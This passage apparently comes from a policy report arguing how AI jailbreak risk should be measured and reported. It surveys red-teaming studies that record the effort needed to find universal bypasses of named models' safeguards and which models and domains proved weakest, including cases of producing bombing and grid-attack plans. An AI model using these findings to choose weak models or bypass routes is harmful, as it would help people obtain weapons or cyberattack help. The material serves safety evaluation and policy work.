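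This figure assumes that the attacker can tell whether a particular layer has been defeated, that whatever defeated it keeps working, and that the separate solutions work together. If the solutions interfere with one another, the attacker may need far more than 300 attempts. If the attacker could see how all three layers responded to every attempt, they could search for all three solutions at once, and the average would fall to about 183.

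| How the layers fail | Chance that a blind attempt passes all three | Average attempts needed | Average with a fourth layer of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| With a shared cause (beta of 0.1) | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Independently, but the attacker defeats them one at a time | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 300 | About 400 |

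A fourth independent layer multiplies the number of attempts a blind attacker needs by a hundred, but it adds only a hundred attempts for an attacker who can defeat the layers one at a time.

A random miss does not make the next one more likely, but a working bypass usually keeps working until the developer fixes it, so the attacker's next success may take only one attempt. Anyone who receives the bypass from the attacker can skip the search.

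The miss rate of 1 in 100 was only ever an average over some mixture of attempts. For a person who holds a working bypass, the rate is close to 1, even though nobody has altered the safeguard. So premise 2 is correct, and the effect is large: identical layers withstood a million attempts on average in one calculation and 300 in another. (How many bypasses exist before anyone finds them is a separate question, which belongs to premise 3.)

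### Can analysts assign a probability to an attack?

Specialists in terrorism had a long argument about the same difficulty with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for systems such as reactors. Analysts using this method list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the method to rank 28 pathogens by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. Its model was an event tree, a branching diagram running from the decision to attack to the casualties. Experts supplied the probabilities that terrorists would choose a particular target or pathogen, much as they might for an earthquake or an equipment fault.

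A committee of the National Research Council, an advisory body unrelated to the nuclear regulator, reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans. The committee wrote that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should first model what the attackers want and can see, then work out their likely choice.

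The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It also wanted to drop the part of the model that dealt with repeated attacks, partly because a first attack would change every assumption behind the calculation. The same concern applies to AI safeguards, since a published bypass may immediately make earlier test results worthless.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these by the expected deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it sounds, because any one plot looks unlikely in advance and an event tree is supposed to add up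 the risk from many plots. Their stronger point is that terrorists pick the option that best serves their aims, so it makes little sense to treat their choices as random.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised a formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds. The formula can go wrong when analysts estimate the two separately, because attackers prefer weak targets. Suppose a site has no guards on half of all days, and an attacker strikes on exactly those days. An analyst who puts both threat and vulnerability at 0.5 will calculate a 25% chance of a successful attack on any given day, when the true figure is 50%. Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence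 and chooses a defence accordingly.

Ezell and colleagues challenged the committee's conclusion and defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, so terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from a natural hazard or an engineered system. Intelligence agencies continuously watch terrorist groups, so in their view the agencies' knowledge, though incomplete, is among the best available. Analysts could turn that knowledge into inputs for the risk analysis and use it alongside other models of how terrorists behave.

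Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a series of small invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and picks the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker knew it. In another case, an attacker with no better information chooses whichever attack the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

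Keeping the analysis secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan and save 900,000 of those lives if that attack succeeds, or protect partly against both and save 800,000 whichever attack succeeds. An analyst who assumes the attacker will choose B recommends defending only against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average.

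But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Partial protection against both plans now saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. The probability of plan A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can research, and the defender can't tell at the outset which is right. Brown and Cox recommend that the defender consider all the possible probabilities and choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest.

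In another of their cases, the defender's records show type A attacks succeeding 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so A looks like the bigger problem. But skilled attackers have mostly used A, and unskilled attackers have mostly used B. Both groups do better with B. Skilled attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI company that looks only at the blocked and successful attempts in its logs could make the same mistake, because the success rates in those logs depend on who has been attacking.

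Ezell's side objected that such toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at the scale of a national assessment. Brown and Cox answered that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The examples refute the claim that attackers make no fundamental difference to the calculation, but they do not show that a defender can model real attackers well enough to do better.

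The two sides were also closer than the exchange suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and the committee held that probability theory suits the task and recommended other models "in addition to" event trees. They objected mainly to probabilities that experts state in advance and that stay the same whatever the defender does. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua apply a later method to terrorism. It accounts for both the opponent's intelligence and the uncertainty about outcomes. The defender models the attacker's decision, including its own uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs, and derives the probability of each attack from that model. The analysis still uses probabilities, but as outputs, which the committee had demanded.

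### What survives of probabilistic risk assessment

The most useful part for AI is the fault tree, which starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the sets of failures that could cause it. In the worked example, one set is a miss by all three layers. Theft of the model's weights is a set on its own, because one theft can defeat all three layers. Both sets exist whether the failures are accidental or deliberate, and an analyst can find them without knowing any probabilities.

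For independent random failures, analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must coincide and add the probabilities of alternative routes when these are small. For a deliberate attacker, it makes more sense to calculate the effort an attack takes. If the attacker has to defeat several layers separately, the efforts add up, as in the worked example's total of 100 + 100 + 100 attempts. If there are alternative routes, the attacker will take the easiest one they can find. If stealing the weights took less effort than getting past the three layers, strengthening the classifiers would do little to stop a capable attacker.

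A safeguard under deliberate attack has no fixed failure rate. Saying that it "fails 1 time in 100" has no clear meaning until someone specifies whose attempts are counted. A conditional estimate can still be useful, such as the chance that an attacker of a stated skill succeeds within 1,000 attempts, but it would have to be updated whenever the safeguard or the known attacks changed.

The lack of fixed rates is a bigger problem for risk assessment than for reporting. Under the nuclear test, a safety function is lost if the system would not have worked in an accident, and judging this doesn't require accident rates. A developer could similarly assume a specific kind of attack and work out whether the safeguards would have stopped it. Premise 2 is therefore true, but it doesn't rule out reporting rules like the nuclear ones.

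However, the effort needed to break an AI safeguard is harder to measure than the strength of a steel barrier. A single new attack idea can suddenly lower the estimate even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The estimate is most useful when the people who produced it seriously tried to break in.

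## What adaptive attacks do to AI safeguards

Tests of real AI systems support premise 2, that a safeguard's failures depend on who is attacking it, how hard and with what budget. In *Security Stress Test*, for example, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three bypasses that took little skill, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests, depending on the domain.

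DeepSeek could have published a failure rate of zero for this model. That figure would have been accurate for requests made without a bypass, but almost 100 percentage points too low for requests that used any of the three bypasses.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, the testers write a list of attacks beforehand and run the same list against every model. This takes fairly little effort and makes models easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attacks to get around the safeguards being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks bypassed most of these defences more than 90% of the time.

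*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much adapting helps an attacker. It tests AI agents, which carry out tasks and read outside material along the way, giving an attacker a chance to manipulate them. In each of the 21 scenarios, the attacker is another AI model that sees each response and can change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defending model remembers nothing from earlier rounds. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. Over all 15 rounds, the figure was between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the defender.

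Some of that rise may come from repetition alone. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each try would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, even without learning anything. So the benchmark is good evidence that a first-attempt score understates what a persistent attacker can do, but weaker evidence that the attackers learned from their failures.

When Jain and colleagues pooled the successes of three attacking models on the benchmark, they had up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model had found. A test with one attacker, even a very good one, can therefore miss more than half of what a varied group would find.

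Defenders with similar overall rates could also differ greatly on a single scenario. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 8.3% of the time and against GPT-5.4 11.1% of the time, but on one scenario they beat Opus in 60% of battles and GPT-5.4 in only 7%. The scenario rates are rough because each comes from just 15 battles, but their 95% confidence intervals (36–80% and 1–30%) do not overlap. An attacker who knew about that scenario could target it, so Opus's average would understate the risk.

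### Who writes the list

The results of even a fixed test depend on the skill of the people who choose the attacks. The best evidence comes from FAR.AI's leaderboard, the comparison in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 simple techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester had picked by hand.

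The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the testers first tried every combination on a few requests and dropped any that failed on more than half of them. A combination counted as a universal bypass if it eventually worked on at least three quarters of a domain's full set.

Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the 500 that the experienced tester chose (77%). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both lists drew on the same 67 techniques, and neither changed in response to the models' behavior. The tester hadn't tailored the choices to a particular model either, so general experience was enough to raise the share of universal combinations more than tenfold.

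The ten pairings of these two models with the five domains still fell in almost the same order of success rate under random attacks as under hand-picked ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). A low-effort random test may therefore be a good way to find a model's weakest domain, even though it badly underestimates how weak that domain is.

The zeros for the two strongest models don't rule out working combinations. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below about 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000. The failure of all 500 hand-picked combinations is stronger evidence that these models are robust, though one person chose them all from the same 67 techniques.

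The scoring left out some successes. A technique that worked on 70% of a domain's requests did not qualify as universal, and a narrow bypass could not count at all. Claude Fable 5 could therefore get a perfect result even though Amazon had already reported a narrow bypass for it. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers judged to be real successes, and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The counts are therefore, if anything, too low. But Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct, so some bypasses may have been less useful to an attacker than they looked.

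### When experts attack the same models

In tests around the end of June 2026, FAR.AI also found no universal bypass for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model before GPT-5.6 Sol. But before the model's release in April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found one for cyber misuse after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports that this bypass worked on every malicious cyber request the company had given the institute, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent.

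These two results are hard to compare directly because OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the institute's finding, and those updates may explain some of the later resistance. The institute could not verify the final version before release because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI ran separate campaigns with other outside testers, and the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber bypass they found. This was again a fixed test, because the bypasses were already known. The result is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed those vulnerabilities, but an outsider can infer very little from it about how long it would take to find another.

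In biology, layering safeguards seems to have helped. Persistent experts got past GPT-5.5's refusal training and obtained answers the model should have refused to give, but a separate classifier identified the serious cases.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with what it called its most comprehensive safeguards to date. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article that draws on OpenAI's documentation, the UK institute still found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The bypasses kept working through long tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them.

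FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal bypass for the same model, if one existed, would cost more than $14,000. A few hours of even a very expensive specialist's time would cost less. OpenAI's fixes could explain part of the gap, but so could the choice of attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, which use the live model's responses to search for a bypass, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, so the leaderboard is least informative about its highest-ranked models.

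The leaderboard is still useful because it shows that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against attacks that other companies' models withstood. Better attackers might break those other models too, but that would not make Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro any more secure. FAR.AI itself calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### From 15 minutes to 1,700 hours

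The effort testers needed to bypass safeguards varies widely between products. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the three bypasses took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Someone had already published the quickest one on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Struppek and colleagues found that it worked unchanged on V4-Pro for 100% of the requests.

FAR.AI's random search cost an estimated $278 to find a universal bypass for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. For cyber misuse alone, the Grok estimate was $24. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and anyone else would have to build something similar first. They are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

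*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute had tested was vulnerable, but the time needed for a bypass ranged from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. The expert effort required differed by a factor of about 40 between two models released six months apart. Developers had evidently concentrated on certain dangers, since a bypass took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones.

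More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to bypasses, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering. A company therefore cannot count on a more capable model being safer from misuse.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports by far the largest human testing effort. The classifiers look for requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal bypass. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the previous generation.

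Anthropic also reports the result as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. That rate measures how much testing it took to find a vulnerability, not the next attacker's chance of success per attempt.

The newest result comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers secret tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two platforms produced plans for mass-casualty bombings, and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO found the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got around them with common techniques, and each plan took less than 12 hours.

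GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also says that the information in the plans was not new, but that the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The 12 hours cover the whole process of getting a plan, so defeating the safeguards may have taken much less. The investigators tested each platform on only one kind of plot, so the tests can't establish that any bypass was universal. But the tests are probably the closest of these studies to real misuse, because the investigators worked covertly on public products and had to deal with suspended accounts.

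| What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Struppek and colleagues) | 15 minutes, using a bypass already public | Worked on 100% of requests |
| Grok 4.5 (Timm and colleagues) | About $58 | Universal bypass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Timm and colleagues) | About $278 | Universal bypass |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse (UK institute, reported by OpenAI) | 6 hours of expert work | Universal bypass |
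| Four public platforms (GAO) | Under 12 hours each | One feasible attack plan from each |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Timm and colleagues) | 1,500 fixed combinations | No universal bypass; estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Second-generation classifiers (Anthropic) | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal bypass |

The tests covered different domains and used different testers, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are almost 300 times as strong as GPT-5.5's safeguards. Anthropic's figure is a total, and a large group of middling testers could well achieve less in 1,700 combined hours than the best specialist would in a week. The UK institute's figure leaves out the years of practice that made six hours enough.

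### Attack effort as a measure

Despite these problems, attack effort is a better measure of a safeguard's strength than a failure rate. A company or regulator can compare the effort with the money, time and skill attackers are likely to have, which they can't do with a claim that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks. Almost anyone who wants a bypass can afford $58. Six hours of expert work would stop most casual users but would be little obstacle to a government's hackers.

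Successful and failed attacks support different conclusions. The six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards showed that a team with those skills and that access needed at most six hours at the time, and a luckier team might have needed less. The 1,700 hours, like FAR.AI's zeros, set only a lower limit on the effort needed, and only for the attacks the testers tried. That limit is more informative when the testers were skilled, varied and free to adapt.

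An estimate of search effort means little once a working bypass is public. Whoever devised the DeepSeek bypass may have worked on it for days, but after publication other people needed 15 minutes to use it.

The value of a bypass to an attacker also depends on how capable the model remains. Some of the bypasses that Anthropic studied cut the model's score on a test of doctoral-level science from 74% to as low as 32%, and a would-be weapon maker would gain less from a model that weakened. But the loss varied between bypasses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so developers can't rely on bypasses to make a model's answers worse.

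OpenAI already describes its safeguards roughly in terms of effort. It says they should make prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable", and it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. It reasons that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow the project. On this view, the relevant measure is the effort needed to get useful help over the whole project. Most of the tests above stop much earlier, when a bypass has worked on a set of separate requests.

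Attackers can also choose between companies. If two models are equally capable, someone refused by Claude Fable 5 can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead, so Fable's stronger safeguards protect the public very little. The effort needed to misuse AI therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough for the purpose. Each company's figure is still informative, particularly when its model can do something dangerous that the others cannot.

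A useful statement of a safeguard's strength would therefore give the domain, the date, the attackers' skill, time and money, and what they achieved. For GPT-5.5, it might be that in April 2026 government experts needed six hours to find a bypass that worked on every cyber request they tried.

### Why the estimates expire

The date of a safeguard test matters because attackers improve. The first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and a public contest with rewards for breaking them produced only one universal bypass. Further testing exposed two broad classes of attack that still worked. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated way to develop universal bypasses, which it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against the classifiers.

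That result may not carry over to the second generation, which Anthropic had rebuilt to address known weaknesses. But it changes how to interpret the earlier hours of human testing, which showed that people found the classifiers very hard to beat. Once software can do the searching, attackers may be limited mainly by computing time, and an estimate in expert hours no longer describes the easiest attack.

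The effort needed to bypass safeguards can also rise, since developers respond to what testers find. The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies describes took about six months. Progress can be uneven even within one company. The hand-picked attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal bypasses for biology, but none of the same attacks was universal for biology on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal bypasses as before or more. Applying an estimate for Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 would therefore have been too pessimistic about biology and possibly too optimistic about the other domains.

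For models with downloadable weights, the effort needed to bypass the safeguards can only fall. DeepSeek can train a more resistant successor, but it cannot repair copies people already have, so a published bypass for those copies will work as long as anyone keeps them. The developer of a closed model can fix the safeguard for every user at once, but outsiders then need a new test to know whether the fix worked. The UK institute could not complete such a test for GPT-5.5 before the model went on sale.

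## Whether every discovered bypass is a latent degraded condition

The UK AI Security Institute's experts found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. In one sense, the safeguards already had this weakness before the experts began. Premise 3 of the argument against the comparison relies on this when it treats every discovered bypass as a latent degraded condition.

The idea of latent conditions comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. In the medical journal BMJ, Reason (2000) contrasted blaming individuals for errors, as forgetful, inattentive or morally weak, with looking at the conditions people work under and trying to build defences that prevent errors or limit the damage. He pictured these defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up.

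RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page on errors in healthcare, divides the holes into two kinds. Latent conditions, such as understaffing and inadequate equipment, come from how people design or manage a system. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Most incidents involve both. Hospitals can find latent conditions through near-miss reports.

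A bypass resembles a latent condition in that the weakness comes from the design and was present before any harm. But in Reason's model, the holes in a system's defenses rarely line up, and the person whose mistake completes the sequence is usually trying to do their job, whereas an attacker looks for the holes on purpose.

Premise 3 is also flawed because a latent weakness does not imply degradation. A safeguard can have a hidden weakness and still meet its specification. For example, a safe rated to resist power tools for 30 minutes has a latent weakness, since a drill will get through eventually, but it is not degraded as long as it lasts the 30 minutes.

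### Three readings of the premise

The most literal version of premise 3, which might be called the existence reading, counts a safeguard as degraded whenever a bypass for it exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The problem is that if every safeguard has some bypass, every safeguard is always degraded, and the term no longer distinguishes a model that an amateur can get past in 15 minutes from classifiers that withstood 1,700 hours of testing with no universal bypass. A company also could not report bypasses it does not know about, so the real trigger for reporting would be discovery. Nuclear regulation avoids this problem by judging a plant against its design basis.

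The baseline reading is closer to the nuclear approach. Under this reading, a safeguard is degraded only when it is weaker than its developer specified or claimed, so a bypass matters if it reveals such a shortfall.

A single bypass may not settle the question. Suppose a developer claims that a skilled team would need 1,000 hours on average to find a universal bypass, and one team finds one in six hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a team would succeed that quickly only about 0.6% of the time, so the claim looks doubtful. But if 100 teams had each searched for six hours, at least one would succeed about 45% of the time even if the claim were true. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing the total hours spent searching, including by those who found nothing.

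On the knowledge reading, discovering a bypass adds to the danger, so premise 3 is wrong to treat discovery as merely revealing a danger that already existed. Finding a crack in a pipe doesn't deepen it, and it usually makes the plant safer because the operator can now repair it. Discovering a bypass has a similar benefit if the developer hears about it. But someone who needed six hours to get past the safeguard the first time may need only a few minutes the next time, and so may anyone they tell.

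The knowledge reading is hard to apply because developers cannot see who knows what. Friendly researchers report their findings, but attackers generally don't. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on software security, examined a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Each year, between 24% and 30% of the vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their public record were in it by the day the record appeared. In those cases, some attackers evidently knew before the public did.

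### Does some bypass always exist?

Theorists have proved several results that seem to favour the existence reading. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour. If the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no single method can answer the question correctly for every program. Language models can read and write programs, so no filter can reliably judge all of those programs by what they would do.

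Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues say that it does not strictly hold for real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited, so they prove a second result for texts of limited length. If the model follows certain instructions perfectly and the filter doesn't know what the user can do with the answer, a filter that judges meaning consistently must either allow everything or block everything. They accept that existing models may not follow those instructions perfectly.

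Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a different limit. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A related theorem about filters that check answers holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but only for a specially constructed model and a matching definition of harm.

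Under these theorems, there are models that no outside filter can protect, but it doesn't follow that any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, though they warn against dismissing it for that reason. A flaw once thought purely theoretical let a thief steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Ball and colleagues' results also apply only to filters with no access to the model's internal workings, so they don't cover refusal training or a classifier that reads the model's internal signals.

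These proofs don't show how long a person would take to find a bypass. A filter can fail on some inputs and still make an attack slow and expensive. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend access controls and user monitoring, which is how computer security handles other problems that have no complete solution.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives a less formal reason to expect bypasses. A model uses examples to learn the boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. No model generalises perfectly, so it will make mistakes near the boundary that attackers can exploit. CNAS adds that developers can still make those mistakes very hard to find.

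Every current safeguard probably has some bypass. Under the existence reading, every safeguard would therefore always count as degraded, which makes that definition useless for deciding what to report.

### Are weaknesses few or endless?

If weaknesses were few, developers could hope to find and fix nearly all of them, and each new discovery would be informative. For about two decades, software security researchers have studied whether weaknesses are few or many.

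Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that if a program has a limited number of vulnerabilities, people should find fewer over time. Rescorla took 1,678 vulnerabilities from a US government index and looked closely at four products: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a significant decline in the rate of discovery. Even an analysis that deliberately favoured depletion implied that finding half the vulnerabilities would take about 2.5 to 3.5 years. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case the supply is effectively infinite.

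In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with more careful data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each vulnerability back to the version in which it first appeared. Of the 140 reported over seven and a half years, 87 were present at the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated with a statistical model that people had found about two thirds of all such vulnerabilities by the end. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became more secure with age.

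So depletion does happen in some well-maintained software, though slowly. But the number of discoveries also depends on how hard people look and how skilled they are, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on either.

AI has since greatly increased the amount of searching. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records, the standard public entries for disclosed vulnerabilities, in the first ten months of 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where they could date the code, severe vulnerabilities at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, with no sign yet of running out. They could date only 2% to 3% of the records outside the Linux kernel, and few records name the tool used to find the vulnerability. Still, the surge in old, serious flaws makes it unlikely that human experts had already found most of them. The new tools may eventually run out of flaws to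 find.

AI bypasses are hard even to count. About 6% of FAR.AI's random combinations of techniques were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. If that share held for every possible combination, over six million would work, but a fix that defeated one technique might eliminate a large share of them.

Software researchers have a similar problem, but it is milder because a software vulnerability is in particular lines of code, whereas an attacker can reword a bypass endlessly. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related vulnerabilities as one if people found them within a few days of each other. The number of bypasses depends on how different two must be to count separately, so the effort needed to find the next one is a more useful measure.

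### How often two people find the same weakness

On the knowledge reading, a bypass that one honest person knows about is fairly harmless unless someone else finds it too. The simplest model of rediscovery assumes that a program has N equally findable flaws and that another party has found k of them. The chance that they already have a flaw you just found is k/N. If they have found 50 flaws, that chance is 5% when the program has 1,000 and 0.05% when it has 100,000. This is why Rescorla argued that an endless supply of flaws would make rediscovery extremely rare.

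Two studies in 2017 measured how often different people find the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities the vendor has not fixed. They checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities other people had found and disclosed. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had at least two independent finders.

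| Study | What it measured | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | All four products | 12.7% |

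The studies looked at different people. People who sell exploits privately and people who report vulnerabilities publicly may want different vulnerabilities and use different methods to find them. Herr and colleagues could also count a second discovery only if it came before the vulnerability became public, so they missed anyone who would have found it later.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate may mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. In the formula, k/N is small if N is large or k is small.

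A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats the two searches as independent. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. The later discovery of the Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL supports Simon's objection, because two teams found it independently within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years.

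AI tools have made it routine for different people to find the same bug independently. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says the kernel's security mailing list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now gets 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct. Every day, different people report the same bug, which he says "never happened before". In *Documentation*, a message to the kernel developers, Tarreau (2026) quotes a proposal from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that they treat any security bug found by AI as public. In a post reproduced in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds blames the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

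Linux therefore seems to have both a large supply of undiscovered bugs and a high rate of rediscovery, a combination one would not expect from Rescorla's reasoning. The two can coexist because people with the same tool all search the same small part of the supply.

Two tests suggest that this overlap is only partial. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether less advanced models could rediscover real vulnerabilities that AI had already found. Across all runs, the models found most of the vulnerabilities, but no single run did. Four passes with one model found roughly 12 to 20 more than a single pass, and spreading the passes over different models found more still. The task was easier than a real search because the models received the files that contained the vulnerabilities.

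*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by Snyk, which sells security software, ran each scan five times. Of the flaws the models found that Snyk's own product had also flagged, 85% appeared in all five scans. Only 14% of the models' other reports did, although some of those may have been false alarms. Nearly everyone who looks will probably find the easy flaws, while finding the harder ones depends on luck and on the choice of model.

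The rate of rediscovery also affects whether publishing a weakness does more harm than good. Rescorla compares two costs. C_priv is the harm that attackers do while they alone know about a flaw, and C_pub is the harm that follows once it is public. Publishing brings C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet brings both costs, but only if an attacker finds the flaw, which has probability p. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

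p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

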